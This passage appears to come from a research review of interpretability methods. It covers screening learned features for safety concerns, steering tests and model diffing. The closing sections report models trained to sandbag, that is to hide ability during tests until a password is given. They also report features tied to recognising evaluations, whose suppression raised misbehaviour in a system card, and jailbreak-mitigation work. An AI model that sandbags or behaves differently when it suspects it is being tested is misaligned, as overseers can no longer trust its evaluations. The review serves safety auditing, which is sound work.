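None of these methods can detect a feature that the crosscoder never learned. Training starts from random values, so a second run on the same data can produce a different set of features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found that two sparse autoencoders for Llama 3 8B, trained identically except for their random seeds, shared only 30% of their features. Smaller models tended to share a higher percentage.

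Jiralerspong and Bricken trained their main crosscoder for Llama and Qwen three times. The table shows which political features they found in each run and whether steering had a clear effect.

| Feature | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Clear effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Communist Party alignment** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Hong Kong's status** | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Taiwan's status** | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
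| **Chinese lending abroad** | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| **American exceptionalism** | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Falun Gong** | Yes | No | No | No |
| **Origins of COVID-19** | Yes | No | No | No |
| **Native Americans** | Yes | No | No | No |
| **Conservative opposition** | Yes | No | No | No |
| **South China Sea** | No | Yes | No | Not reported |

Half of the ten features appeared in only one run. A developer who had done only the second run would have missed the American exceptionalism feature, one of the study's main findings.

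Anthropic describes the findings as reasonably consistent, because the Communist Party feature appeared in five out of five tests and the American exceptionalism feature in four out of five. The five tests are the three runs in the table plus two with fewer reserved features. Five out of five is limited evidence of reliability, because a feature with only a 55% chance of being found in each test would still be found in all five about 5% of the time.

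In the last column, all five features with a clear effect reappeared in at least one of the other two runs, and none of the four without a clear effect did. If the two properties were unrelated, the probability of this split would be 1 in 126. The researchers may have looked harder for their main findings in the later runs, which could partly explain the pattern. But it suggests that features that reappear are more likely to affect behaviour, and a reviewer could use reappearance to rank the flags.

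Gerasimov and colleagues found similar evidence on a much larger scale. They trained 96 sparse autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run had a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Ten times as much training reduced this unstable group only to about 8%.

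Removing unstable features did little damage to the reconstruction or to the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as stable ones to make up for their lower activity. Unstable features responded more often to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. GPT-5 could identify whether a feature was stable with 88% accuracy from its description alone, so a screen could roughly estimate stability this way without repeat runs.

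Discarding every feature that fails to reappear would be risky, though. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features from different runs occupy much the same region of the activation space. Each run seems to divide that region differently, so the information may be present even when a particular feature isn't. A possible example is the third run in the table, which has no separate Taiwan feature but has a Communist Party feature whose description mentions Taiwan's status, along with Tibet and the Tiananmen Square protests.

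A screen can raise recall by combining the shortlists from several runs. A feature with a two in three chance of appearing in any one run has a 96% chance of appearing in at least one of three. Each crosscoder took only about a day to train on a single graphics processor. Most of the extra work comes after training, because every run needs a new set of descriptions and flags, and reviewers must check the false alarms from all of them.

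Each step misses some features, so the whole process has lower recall than any single step. Suppose a feature that matters has a two in three chance of appearing in a run, an 87% chance of passing the detection cut-off (the rate for live features in the Qwen set), and a 95% chance of being flagged. The recall of the whole process is then about 55%. Combining three runs would raise it to between 79% and 91%, depending on whether the later steps fail on the same features every time.

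## Choosing features by their descriptions or by their activity

A screening model can miss a feature because its description is vague or sounds harmless. Researchers can avoid this problem by ignoring descriptions and choosing the features that are more active on harmful text than on harmless text. This requires examples of the harm, so it works only for concerns that someone has already thought of. Several studies from 2026 use one of these methods or combine them, and one compares the two on the same collection of features.

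### An audit of relevance judgements

In *Less is Enough*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) had people check a model's judgements of which features were relevant. They wanted to find relevant features that a training set failed to activate, then write new examples that would activate them. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each feature, GPT-4o-mini summarized the ten pieces of text that activated it most and rated the feature's relevance to a task as "Yes", "Probably", "Maybe" or "No". The researchers discarded only the features rated "No".

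Two graduate-level annotators then used the same pieces of text to judge a random sample of the selected features. A feature counted as relevant or irrelevant only if both annotators agreed, and otherwise it counted as unclear.

| Task | Relevant | Irrelevant | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Toxicity detection** | 84% | 5% | 11% |
| **Reward modelling** | 85% | 6% | 9% |
| **Instruction following** | 86% | 4% | 10% |

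Toxicity detection, which here means recognizing harmful or abusive requests, is the closest of the three tasks to a safety screen. Its precision is between 84% and 95%, depending on how many of the unclear features are relevant. Sampling error adds several points of uncertainty. The paper gives the sample size as 100 features per task in the text but 200 in the table.

Precision this high is plausible because the criterion is easy to meet. A feature for questions about burglary counts as relevant to toxicity regardless of how it affects the model's output. The annotators also saw the same text as GPT-4o-mini, so text that was unrepresentative of the feature would have misled both.

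The audit can't be used to estimate recall, because the researchers sampled only features that GPT-4o-mini had selected. Suppose it selected 1,000 features, of which 840 are relevant. If 0.1% of the other 64,536 are also relevant, it missed about 65 and its recall is 93%. If 1% are relevant, it missed about 645 and its recall is 57%.

For *SAFER*, Shi and colleagues drew their random sample of 500 features from the whole collection, including features that GPT-4o would reject. GPT-4o and people gave the same rating to four fifths of the sample and ratings one or two points apart to about 15%, and no ratings differed by more. But these figures combine all rating levels, so they don't show how many of the features that people rated 5 would have been missed because GPT-4o rated them lower.

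*Less is Enough* deliberately flipped 20% of its relevance labels, and the score of the resulting toxicity classifier fell only from 62.6 to 59.7 out of 100. A model can still learn most of what it needs from a training set that lacks some features. Missing a feature is a bigger problem in a safety review, because that feature may be an important one.

### Scoring features by how often they activate

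Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, wanted to build a small set of examples for safety training. They used a public sparse autoencoder for Llama-3.1-8B with 131,072 features and ran the model on two sets of prompts. One was TRIDENT-Edge, a collection of harmful requests, and the other was Alpaca, a collection of general instructions. For each feature $j$, they calculated $p_j$, the share of prompts in a set that activate the feature at least once, and converted it to log-odds:

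$$\mathrm{logodds}(p_j) = \log\frac{p_j + \epsilon}{1 - p_j + \epsilon}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero and the logarithm of zero. A feature's score is the difference between the two sets:

$$\mathrm{Score}(j) = \mathrm{logodds}(p_j^{\text{safe}}) - \mathrm{logodds}(p_j^{\text{gen}})$$

The label "safe" refers to the safety dataset, which consists of harmful requests. A positive score means the feature is active on a larger share of harmful requests than of general instructions.

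The researchers chose log-odds over a simple difference in frequency so that rare features could also get high scores. For example, a feature active on 2% of harmful requests and 0.1% of general instructions scores about 3.0. A feature active on 60% and 50% scores only 0.4, although the difference in percentage points is much larger. A feature for biological weapons will rarely be active even on harmful requests, so a simple difference could rank it below a feature for question marks.

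Li, Yu and colleagues classify every feature with a positive score as safety-related. This threshold is so low that a feature passes if it is active on a single harmful request and no general instructions. Of the 77,291 features that TRIDENT-Edge activated, 54,390 passed. That is 41% of the whole collection, which is too many for a reviewer to use as a shortlist.

The ranking is more useful than the cut-off. The researchers labelled the 50 highest-scoring features by hand, based on their descriptions, and judged 40 of them safety-related, compared with none of the 50 lowest-scoring features. Features for biological weapons, torture, sexual assault and legal loopholes rank near the top, and features for punctuation and computer code rank near the bottom. The researchers applied the label broadly, though, and counted features for electoral processes and women's health as safety-related.

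The ten unrelated features near the top show how activity can mislead. One is for roles in academia, and it scores highly because harmful requests often use academic research as a pretext, while the general instructions do not. Another is described as being about pedicures, but it may respond to the first letters of "pedophile", much as the coffee feature responded to "coffin". If so, its description is incomplete and it does activate on harmful requests, but it is still not a feature for abuse.

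The highest scores also depend on the choice of $\epsilon$. The top score, 15.9, means the odds of activation are about 8 million times higher on harmful requests. With tens of thousands of prompts, a ratio that large is practically impossible unless the feature was never active on the general instructions. For such features, $\epsilon$ takes the place of the zero frequency, and the score ranks them by how often they activate on harmful requests.

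### The two methods on the same features

Li, Yu and colleagues selected features by description, using 129,130 existing descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public database. They gave these in batches to the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with a prompt to label each feature "yes" or "no" for whether it was safety-related. Unlike Jiralerspong and Bricken's flagging prompt, this one included no passages and no list of concerns, so it left the meaning of "safety-related" to the model. The model labeled 11,470 features "yes", or 9%.

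The researchers made both selections for TRIDENT-Edge and for OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that sound harmful. The table includes only features that were active on these prompts. The last row shows the overlap expected if the model had picked the same number of active features at random.

| | TRIDENT-Edge | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| **Active features** | 77,291 | 65,322 |
| **Chosen by activity** | 54,390 | 30,861 |
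| **Chosen by description** | 8,718 | 7,956 |
| **Chosen by both** | 7,509 | 5,480 |
| **Share of description choices also chosen by activity** | 86% | 69% |
| **Share expected by chance** | 70% | 47% |

Selection by activity is so permissive that chance alone would produce an overlap of 70%, so the observed 86% does not show strong agreement. In the other direction, the model reading descriptions chose only 14% of the features that were selected by activity on TRIDENT-Edge, though most of the features it left out are probably irrelevant.

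On TRIDENT-Edge, 1,209 features had safety-related descriptions but were no more active on harmful requests than on general instructions. Some of these descriptions may be wrong. Others may be right but refer to a danger that few of the requests mention, which would make the activity score misleading. A reviewer could learn a lot about both methods from a sample of these features.

Li, Yu and colleagues instead compared the methods by training models. For each set of features, they chose 1,200 harmful requests from TRIDENT-Edge and 1,200 harmless ones from OR-Bench, favoring short requests that together activated as many of the features as possible. Other models rewrote the harmless requests to sound more alarming and supplied suitable answers. The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B-Base on each set of 2,400 examples and tested the resulting models on nine benchmarks.

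| | Llama, by activity | Llama, by description | Qwen, by activity | Qwen, by description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **"Recall"** | 95.6 | 95.6 | 90.3 | 91.1 |
| **"Precision"** | 72.3 | 60.9 | 84.1 | 81.2 |
| **F1** | 82.3 | 74.4 | 87.1 | 85.9 |

The names of the first two rows can easily mislead a reader who is interested in feature screening. They describe how the trained models respond to requests and not how well either method finds features. "Recall" is 100% minus the average rate of unsafe responses. "Precision" is 100% minus the average rate at which the model refuses harmless requests, so it corresponds to one minus a false-positive rate. F1 combines the two:

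$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Selection by activity gave a higher F1 on both models, by 7.9 points on Llama and 1.2 on Qwen, almost entirely because the models refused fewer harmless requests. On harmful requests, the two methods did equally well on Llama, and selection by description did slightly better on Qwen, even though it used less than a sixth as many features from TRIDENT-Edge.

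The researchers conclude that a model's judgements of descriptions work well for choosing features linked to harmful requests, but poorly for choosing features linked to harmless requests that sound harmful. This makes sense because a description mostly identifies a subject, and a question about killing a computer process shares some subject matter with a question about killing a person. An activity score can also pick up wording and style typical of the harmless requests.

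However, the experiment is only indirect evidence about screening. A large and impure set of features could be good for choosing varied training examples but useless as a shortlist. Li, Yu and colleagues accept the impurity because they consider missing a risk worse than including a redundant one. In their work, a false alarm leads to a slightly less useful training example, and no person has to investigate the alarm.

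### The choice of texts to compare

An activity score picks up every difference between two sets of text, including irrelevant ones such as the academic role-playing. Matching the texts more closely removes many of the irrelevant differences. Three other studies compare closely matched texts: *Safe-SAIL* (Weng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) and *SAFER*.

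| Study | Texts compared | Features it tends to find |
|---|---|---|
| Li, Yu and colleagues | Harmful requests and general instructions | Harmful subjects and the usual style of harmful requests |
| Weng and colleagues | A text with a harmful concept and a rewritten version without it | Specific harmful concepts |
| Assogba and colleagues | A harmful request alone and inside a jailbreak | Changes that the jailbreak causes |
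| Shi and colleagues | Preferred and rejected responses to the same request | Safe and unsafe ways of responding |

To defend models against jailbreaks, Assogba and colleagues selected features by their activity, without using descriptions. They used 2,020 pairs, each made up of a harmful request and a jailbreak template containing that request word for word. For each feature, they compared its average activity on the words of the request with and without the surrounding template. The request is the same in both cases, so its subject cannot explain a difference in activity.

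They then removed features that changed in more than 95% of pairs, since these probably reflected the templates' general style, and ran a statistical test on the rest with a correction for testing tens of thousands of features at once. They ranked the features that passed by

$$R_f = \frac{|\mathrm{median}(D_f)|}{\mathrm{std}(D_f) + \epsilon}$$

where $D_f$ is the set of differences for feature $f$ across the pairs. A feature ranks highly if its typical change is large compared with how much the change varies.

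Finally, the researchers steered the model with the top features to undo the change. On all four models they tested, this gave a better balance between safety and usefulness than steering without a sparse autoencoder. It also worked on kinds of jailbreak not used to select the features. This is good evidence that the selected features matter as a group, but it does not establish that any particular feature matters, because effective protection often required tens or hundreds of them.

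A screen by description might miss many of these features. If a jailbreak works by making the model treat a request as fiction, the features that change could have descriptions about stories or characters, with nothing in them to make a screening model flag them. The activity-based method applies only to jailbreaks that contain the original request, though, and does not cover other dangers.

### Combining activity and descriptions

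Weng and colleagues use activity to decide which features are worth describing. They worked with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and collected 10,000 pairs of texts about pornography, politics, violence and terrorism. A language model wrote the second text in each pair by removing the harmful concept and changing as little else as possible. In one pair, terrorist organizations have taken over a military camp in a video game, and the second text replaces them with "enemy forces".

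The researchers judge each feature by how well it detects a concept. At least 75% of the paired texts that activate the feature must contain the concept, and the feature must be active on more than 20% of the texts that contain it. The researchers call these measures precision and recall, but they describe a single feature, not the whole screen. For example, a feature that is active on 30 of 100 texts with the concept and 6 of the 100 rewritten without it has 83% precision and 30% recall, so it passes. The recall threshold is low because a feature usually covers only part of a broad concept such as violence.

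Only the features that pass get a description. At one layer, the method found 1,160 safety features in a collection of 20,480, so about 94% of the collection didn't need descriptions from the model. The final database has descriptions of 1,758 features in the four domains.

Weng and colleagues report generating about 55% fewer tokens in a different step, the scoring of descriptions. They score by simulation, and predicting a feature's activity for every token takes a lot of output, so they divide each text into eight segments and ask the model only whether the feature is active in each one. The resulting scores correlate at 0.8 with those from the full method.

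The number of safety features also depended heavily on how the researchers trained the sparse autoencoder. In the same part of the same layer, they found 366 safety features with 20 features active at a time, 1,160 with 200, 264 with 1,000, and none with 2,000. A developer who screens the features of only one autoencoder could therefore miss most of the safety features in another, whichever selection method they use.

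Li, Yu and colleagues found something similar when they continued training their sparse autoencoder on a mixture that was half safety-related text. The new version had features for "Developer Mode" responses and other common jailbreak templates, and for money laundering and stalking.

*SAFER* also filters by activity first, but it compares responses instead of requests. Add up a feature's activity over all preferred responses to get $h_i^+$ and over all rejected ones to get $h_i^-$. The feature's score is

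$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

where $C$ is the average of $h^+ + h^-$ over all features. The constant stops a feature with very little activity from getting an extreme score by chance, but it also works against rare features. Suppose $C$ is 40. A feature with totals of 60 and 20 scores 0.33, while one with totals of 3 and 1 scores 0.05, although both are three times as active on preferred responses. The log-odds score does the opposite and favours rare features. For a rare danger, log-odds is the better choice, at the price of more noise.

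Only 32 of the 16,384 features had both a large positive or negative score and the top relevance rating from GPT-4o. When features were chosen by activity, the 100 with the largest scores mostly had ratings close to 5, while the ratings of 100 random features were spread across the scale.

Shi and colleagues tested whether the 32 features mattered by using them to sabotage a reward model. They picked the training examples in which these features most strongly favoured the safe response, swapped the labels so that the unsafe response counted as better, and retrained the model. Swapping 5% of the labels reduced the model's safety score from 92.3 to 71.8 without harming its performance on ordinary chat. When GPT-4o-mini chose the examples by reading the responses, the score fell only to 91.9. A stronger model might have chosen better, but the result suggests that a feature's activity can contain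 information that a model reading the text misses.

A feature's activity can also show that its description is misleading. The feature with the highest score in the collection is described as relating to engaging in or promoting harmful, explicit or discriminatory content, yet it is more active on the preferred responses. Another feature's description emphasizes respect, consent and the avoidance of harm, but Shi and colleagues list it among the features that are more active on rejected responses. A reviewer who relied on the descriptions would probably have expected the opposite in both cases.

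Both combined methods require a feature to pass two tests, which improves precision but reduces recall. If each test finds 80% of the features that matter and their errors are independent, only 64% of those features pass both tests, while 96% pass at least one. A screen meant for high recall should therefore flag features that pass either test and rank those that pass both first.

Adding an activity test to Jiralerspong and Bricken's screen would take little compute. Li, Yu and colleagues report that selection took 10.7 milliseconds per prompt on one graphics processor, so 19,000 prompts would take less than four minutes. Because the test doesn't need descriptions, it would also work for the 4,051 live features that the crosscoder study excluded for poor detection scores.

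### Comparing what the models write

Developers can also compare two models without using features. They give both models the same prompts and have a language model look for consistent differences in the answers. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) uses this approach and finds that simple methods are competitive.

That is a serious challenge to feature screening, which needs a trained crosscoder, hundreds of thousands of queries and then steering to find out whether a feature affects behaviour. Comparing the models' answers shows differences in behaviour directly. It would also have avoided many of the false alarms in the crosscoder study, such as the pairs of features for hacking and violence, because both models refused requests on those subjects in much the same way.

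Comparing models' outputs finds only the differences that the prompts bring out. If nobody asks about Taiwan, the comparison will not show that one model repeats the Chinese government's position. A crosscoder can learn a feature for Taiwan from ordinary web text, and a reviewer who sees that feature can then ask the models about the subject. Neither method is likely to find a behaviour that depends on a secret trigger if the trigger never appears in the text it uses. A developer with limited time should probably start with the outputs, because they take less work to compare and are easier to interpret, and then use features to look for subjects that the prompts left out.

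### Concerns without test data

Selecting features by their activity depends entirely on the examples used. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that their four domains leave out privacy leaks, models that copy themselves, and deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' goals. Examples of violence are easy to collect, but for deceptive alignment researchers would need records of a model actually deceiving its developers, not just stories about one.

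For example, claims that the United States is superior to other countries are probably no more common in TRIDENT-Edge than in ordinary instructions, so the American exceptionalism feature would get a low score. Someone could easily find it by collecting nationalist texts, but only if they already suspected that the model had such a tendency. A person or model reading the feature descriptions might notice it without that suspicion.

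Choosing features by their activity sometimes finds concerns that choosing by description misses, because a large collection of harmful requests can include subjects that the author of a short prompt forgot. For example, the feature with the highest log-odds score on TRIDENT-Edge concerns copyright and its legal implications, which Jiralerspong and Bricken's list of concerns does not include.

Even with good examples, a feature may be inactive on some of the cases that matter. Weng and colleagues found three features that were active on the addresses of pornographic websites but barely active on OnlyFans, which the model confidently identified as an adult site. They also compared a request involving child exploitation in English and Hindi. In English, features for sexual exploitation were active and the model refused, but in Hindi the same features were weaker and the model gave a harmful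 answer. A screen that looks for high activity would have missed the Hindi case, because the warning sign was too little activity in features related to harm.

Language models can write test data for a new concern in minutes, but someone has to name the concern first. To find dangers that nobody has named, developers still rely on reading the feature descriptions, which contain errors, without a specific concern in mind, or on comparing what the models write across a very wide range of prompts.

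## From a flag to a confirmed finding

A flag only makes a feature a candidate. A reviewer still has to read the texts that activate it, steer the model with it to see what changes, check that the effect is specific, and find out whether the model behaves this way without steering. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend this kind of process, which they call "screen-and-verify". They present eight features as confirmed, but did not put all eight through the same tests.

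Reviewers first read the passages that activate a feature, because reading takes little time and can change what they test next. For example, the description of Qwen's Falun Gong feature covers the persecution of the movement's followers and objectivism, a philosophy that puts individual rights above collective interests. The passages might share a single idea, such as individuals in conflict with the state, or they might cover two unrelated subjects. In either case, a steering test that asked only about the Falun Gong could miss the feature's effect.

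### What steering can prove

To steer a model, Jiralerspong and Bricken change the activations $x$ of every token while the model runs:

$$x' = x + \alpha \, s_{max} \, d$$

Here $d$ is the feature's direction, $s_{max}$ is the feature's highest activity in the training data, and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. Setting $\alpha = 1$ adds the feature at $s_{max}$, and a negative $\alpha$ suppresses it.

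Even a steering strength of 1 is unnatural, because it adds the feature's maximum activation at every token, and the feature normally reaches that maximum on very few. If the output changes, the direction can produce the behaviour when it is added artificially, but the feature may still play no part in the model's ordinary behaviour.

Suppressing a feature gives better evidence about a model's ordinary behaviour. If the model answers more frankly when researchers subtract a feature, the feature probably contributed to its evasiveness. But the formula subtracts the same amount from every token, even where the feature is inactive, which can push the activations to values they would not normally take. A cleaner test would subtract only the feature's actual activity on each token, $f(x)$, using $x' = x - f(x)\,d$. Jiralerspong and Bricken do not report such a test.

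### Thirty prompts and a judge

A few striking answers could be due to chance. In earlier experiments on 29 features related to social bias, Anthropic tested whether steering reliably changes a model's behaviour and whether it damages the model's other abilities.

For five of their eight features, Jiralerspong and Bricken chose 30 prompts and generated answers at a range of strengths. Claude 4.1 Opus then scored each answer from 1 to 5 for the behaviour in question and for coherence.

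The prompts for testing the Chinese government alignment feature were neutral questions about subjects such as Tibet and the treatment of government critics. Open discussion scored 1, a smooth refusal 3 and obvious propaganda 5. In both Qwen and DeepSeek, amplifying the feature raised the score, suppressing it lowered the score, and the answers remained coherent. Qwen normally declined to answer when asked about June 4th, 1989, the date of the Tiananmen Square crackdown. With the feature suppressed at a strength of −1.5, it described the protests and the military's response. With the feature amplified at +2, it defended the government's actions as a way to maintain stability.

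The score measures alignment with the government, not accuracy. DeepSeek normally denied that China conceals ecological disasters. At −3 it said that China does conceal them, but unintentionally. That answer is less favourable to the government but not obviously more accurate.

Amplifying the American exceptionalism feature also strongly changed Llama's answers while leaving them mostly coherent. When asked which nation is the pinnacle of human achievement, Llama normally listed Singapore, Norway, Switzerland, Finland and Canada. With the feature amplified at a strength of just 0.5, it put the United States first for its economy, military, technology and human rights. Suppressing the feature had no notable effect.

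The copyright feature was tested on two sets of 30 prompts. Suppressing it made GPT-OSS less likely to refuse requests for well-known texts, such as the opening of a Harry Potter novel, and amplifying it led to refusals of harmless requests. Answers became much less coherent, and the model usually invented text instead of reproducing the original. In the published examples, the answers at a steering strength of −4 also lack the reasoning where the model normally notes that a text is copyrighted and decides to refuse. Suppression may therefore work partly by disrupting that reasoning.

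A milder example is more convincing. At +0.8, the model generated reasoning about whether an explanation of photosynthesis might be copyrighted, concluded that a summary was allowed, and answered sensibly. General damage to the model would probably not produce such a specific concern.

The evidence for the ChatGPT identity feature is weaker. GPT-OSS mentioned ChatGPT reliably only once its answers had started to break down. At +4, it kept repeating that the user had said "You are ChatGPT, a large language model". The judge gave the top score for six or more mentions, so a model stuck in a loop would easily get it. The repeated sentence also resembles the standard instructions developers give a chatbot at the start of a conversation, so the feature may represent that text rather than the model's own identity.

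For the other three features, on Hong Kong, Taiwan and Chinese lending abroad, the published evidence consists of Qwen's answers to "What's on your mind?" With the Hong Kong feature at +1.5, Qwen generated a statement of loyalty to the country, and at +3 its output switched to Chinese. With the Taiwan feature at +3, Qwen generated a claim to be the only legitimate government of China.

| Feature | 30-prompt test | Effect of suppression | Coherence when steered |
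|---|---|---|---|
| **Chinese government alignment (Qwen)** | Yes | Franker answers | Maintained |
| **Chinese government alignment (DeepSeek)** | Yes | Franker answers | Maintained |
| **American exceptionalism (Llama)** | Yes | None of note | Maintained |
| **Copyright refusal (GPT-OSS)** | Yes | Fewer refusals | Falls sharply |
| **ChatGPT identity (GPT-OSS)** | Yes | None reported | Falls before the effect is reliable |
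| **Hong Kong, Taiwan, Chinese lending (Qwen)** | No | None that was interpretable | Not scored |

The two features for Chinese government alignment have the best support, because steering works in both directions and the answers stay coherent.

### Is the effect specific?

Jiralerspong and Bricken tested whether the American exceptionalism feature represented national pride in general by amplifying it and asking Llama to describe China, India and Italy. A feature for national pride should have produced praise of those countries, but Llama described the United States instead. Similarly, when they amplified Qwen's alignment feature and asked about controversies in other countries, Qwen began to talk about the Communist Party.

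These tests rule out a general feature for pride or propaganda, but they are less useful for telling whether a feature represents an attitude or only a subject. Qwen's normal answer about Hong Kong already calls it an inalienable part of China, so any feature that turned the conversation to Hong Kong might produce official language. The Hong Kong feature could represent only the subject, while the attitude comes from elsewhere in the model. One check would be to amplify a neutral feature, such as one for Chinese geography, and see whether the answers also become more favourable to the government. This objection applies less to the general alignment feature, because suppressing that feature changes Qwen's answer to the same question.

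Jiralerspong and Bricken also report that steering the other model in each comparison had almost no effect. This result is hard to interpret because they fix a reserved feature's direction in the other model at zero, so steering with it would change nothing. They must have used some other direction, but they do not explain how they obtained it. If they translated the feature from one model to the other, a bad translation would also have had no effect.

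### The exclusivity score

The exclusivity score relies on such a translation. As described earlier, the researchers use a trained map to transfer a feature's direction from one model to the other:

$$d_{target} = W d_{source} + b$$

They steer the original model with $d_{source}$ and the other model with $d_{target}$ on three open-ended prompts, at eleven strengths from 0 to 10. Claude first rates how clear the effect is in the original model, and they discard features rated below 3 out of 5. Each remaining feature's score is 6 minus Claude's rating of how similarly the two models behave.

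For example, a feature for 3D vectors steered both models towards mathematics. Claude rated the similarity 4, which gives an exclusivity score of 2. The researchers checked 25 of Claude's ratings by hand.

All eight confirmed features have the top score of 5, but so do features for hiking trails and leap years, and it is hard to believe that only one of the two models can represent a leap year. As noted earlier, a failed translation can also produce the top score, and the formula suggests a possible cause. The constant $b$ belongs in a map between whole activations, but a feature's direction is a difference between activations, and in a difference the constant cancels out:

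$$\bigl(W(x + d) + b\bigr) - \bigl(Wx + b\bigr) = Wd$$

If the researchers used the formula as printed, they added the same unrelated vector, $b$, to every translated feature. This could explain why Qwen produced variations on "the user is the user" whether they steered it with translated features for floating islands or for legal language. Recalculating the scores without $b$ would show whether this explanation is right.

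The score also depends on model outputs that are barely coherent. By a strength of 7, many of the published answers are nonsense, and Claude has instructions to ignore incoherence and judge only the subject. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a feature is exclusive to one model.

### Ordinary behaviour

A developer mainly needs to know what a model does without steering. Anthropic reports that, without steering, DeepSeek readily attempts to reproduce copyrighted text when asked, while GPT-OSS often refuses. Qwen's unsteered answers about Tiananmen Square and Hong Kong also match what its alignment feature seems to do.

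The case for the American exceptionalism feature is much weaker. Llama's normal answers in the published examples are balanced, and its list of the most accomplished nations leaves out the United States. Suppressing the feature also has no effect. This evidence suggests that the feature can make Llama's answers boastful about America but rarely does. It might still matter in conversations that activate it strongly, and a reviewer could look for those in records of ordinary use.

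None of these tests shows why a model has a feature. Anthropic acknowledges that the developers may have trained the behaviour deliberately, or that the model may have picked it up from its data.

### Clear descriptions without a steering effect

Steering had no clear effect for four features that looked relevant: Qwen's features for the Falun Gong and the origins of COVID-19, and Llama's features for Native Americans and conservative opposition. Jiralerspong and Bricken suspect that such features are finer-grained or merely correlated aspects of the broader features that do affect behaviour.

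Flagged features that don't affect behaviour are false alarms for a reviewer looking for causes of behaviour, but a failed steering test is only weak evidence that a feature has no effect. Several features may contribute to the same behaviour, so that changing one makes little difference. A feature may also have an effect only in conversations about its subject. The 30 questions on Chinese government alignment include one about the Falun Gong and one about the origins of the coronavirus, so the researchers could have suppressed the matching feature while asking each question. They could also have suppressed several related features together. If Qwen's answers still did not change, it would be reasonable to call the flags false alarms, but until then "unconfirmed" is a better label.

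### Eight findings from 1,063 flags

The researchers confirmed eight of the 1,063 flagged features, a yield of 0.75%. This yield can't be treated as the screen's precision because the paper does not report how many of the flagged features they steered. They steered at least 12, counting the eight successes and the four features without a clear effect. The share with a clear effect would be two thirds if they steered only those 12, 8% if they steered 100, and 0.75% only if they steered all 1,063. They also present the eight as their clearest examples, so there may be others with weaker effects.

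Some of the eight features may not have been flagged. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that these features passed the filter, but they do not publish the screening model's verdicts, and the descriptions of the American exceptionalism and ChatGPT features could have received a NO.

The yield is also a poor measure of how well the screen finds surprises. Six of the eight features are ideological, a kind the researchers expected. The copyright feature surprised them, and they do not say whether the ChatGPT feature did, so the 1,063 flags led to one or two surprises.

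Steering every flagged feature would give a much better estimate. With the three prompts and eleven strengths of the exclusivity test, 1,063 features require about 35,000 answers of at most 200 tokens each. That is at most about 7 million tokens, compared with the 100 million the researchers processed to train each crosscoder. A judge model could discard features with no visible effect and pass the rest to a person, who would decide whether the effect matters, since even a very clear effect may be harmless, as with floating islands. Repeating the test on 1,063 unflagged features would also show whether flagged features are more likely to have harmful effects.

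### Suspicious features in audits

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a review that stopped before steering. In the game, one team trained models to sandbag, or hide an ability during a test, and another team tried to identify them. After the game, the researchers examined the learned features of two sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak, using a public sparse autoencoder for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which both models are based on.

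Features for programming errors, hedging and refusal tended to appear more often among the most active features of Cedar and Oak than among those of the original Llama. But Llama's most active feature during the tests was "The assistant explaining why it cannot fulfil an unethical request", although the tests involved no explicit refusals. This feature was not among Llama's top 20 on ordinary instructions, so an auditor could easily have concluded that Llama, the honest model, was hiding something.

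Another feature, for acknowledging that information may be incorrect, seemed more promising. It was more active during tests in Cedar than in the original Llama or in Cedar given the password that restored its full ability, but only after the researchers adjusted for its lower activity in Cedar on ordinary instructions. Its strength also correlated only weakly with the amount of sandbagging. The team playing the game would not have had the original model or the password for comparison. Taylor and colleagues did no steering, and they remained divided on how useful the features would have been.

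Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the report on the model's safety tests, compares an early version from training with the final one. Researchers ranked features by how much their average activity had increased between the two versions on tests that tempt a model to misbehave. Four stood out: fake or suspicious content, fictional content, machine-generated text, and discussions of AI safety. People had rewritten the automatic descriptions of all four. The increased activity of these features suggested that the model had become more likely to recognize a test.

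A model screening for harmful topics would surely flag the features for sexual roleplay and harmful instructions in the same lists, but it would probably miss the relevant one, "machine-generated text".

The researchers then suppressed these four features, six related ones and four directions derived from pairs of prompts. On 100 test scenarios, the unsteered model never misbehaved, and it mentioned that it might be in a test more than 80% of the time. Suppressing any of the 14 directions made such remarks less common, and suppressing some raised the rate of misbehaviour, to 8% or 9% at most. Steering with ten random features at the same strength reduced the remarks less and caused no misbehaviour, so these effects are unlikely to come from a general disturbance of the model. The crosscoder study reports no comparison with random features.

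With steering, misbehaviour rose to a few percent in scenarios about sabotaging research but stayed at zero in those about financial crime. Anthropic also checked 1,000 unsteered answers from the early version. Among those that did not mention a test, the activity of the four features predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance. The features therefore seem to have a small influence on the model's ordinary behaviour.

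Anthropic's 2026 *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* also lists learned features among the practical tools of its alignment assessment. *Turn-Averaged Sparse Autoencoders*, by Der, Kamath and Thompson, describes the usual procedure as finding transcripts with worrying behaviour, then identifying the important features active in them. This avoids most of the false alarms of a topic screen because every investigation starts from something the model did, but it cannot find a behaviour that has not yet appeared in a transcript.

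Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Mythos Preview, described earlier, used features to flag transcripts in which a feature's peak activity was in the top 1% compared with a reference set. A flagged transcript includes an example of the model's behavior, which a flagged feature description lacks.

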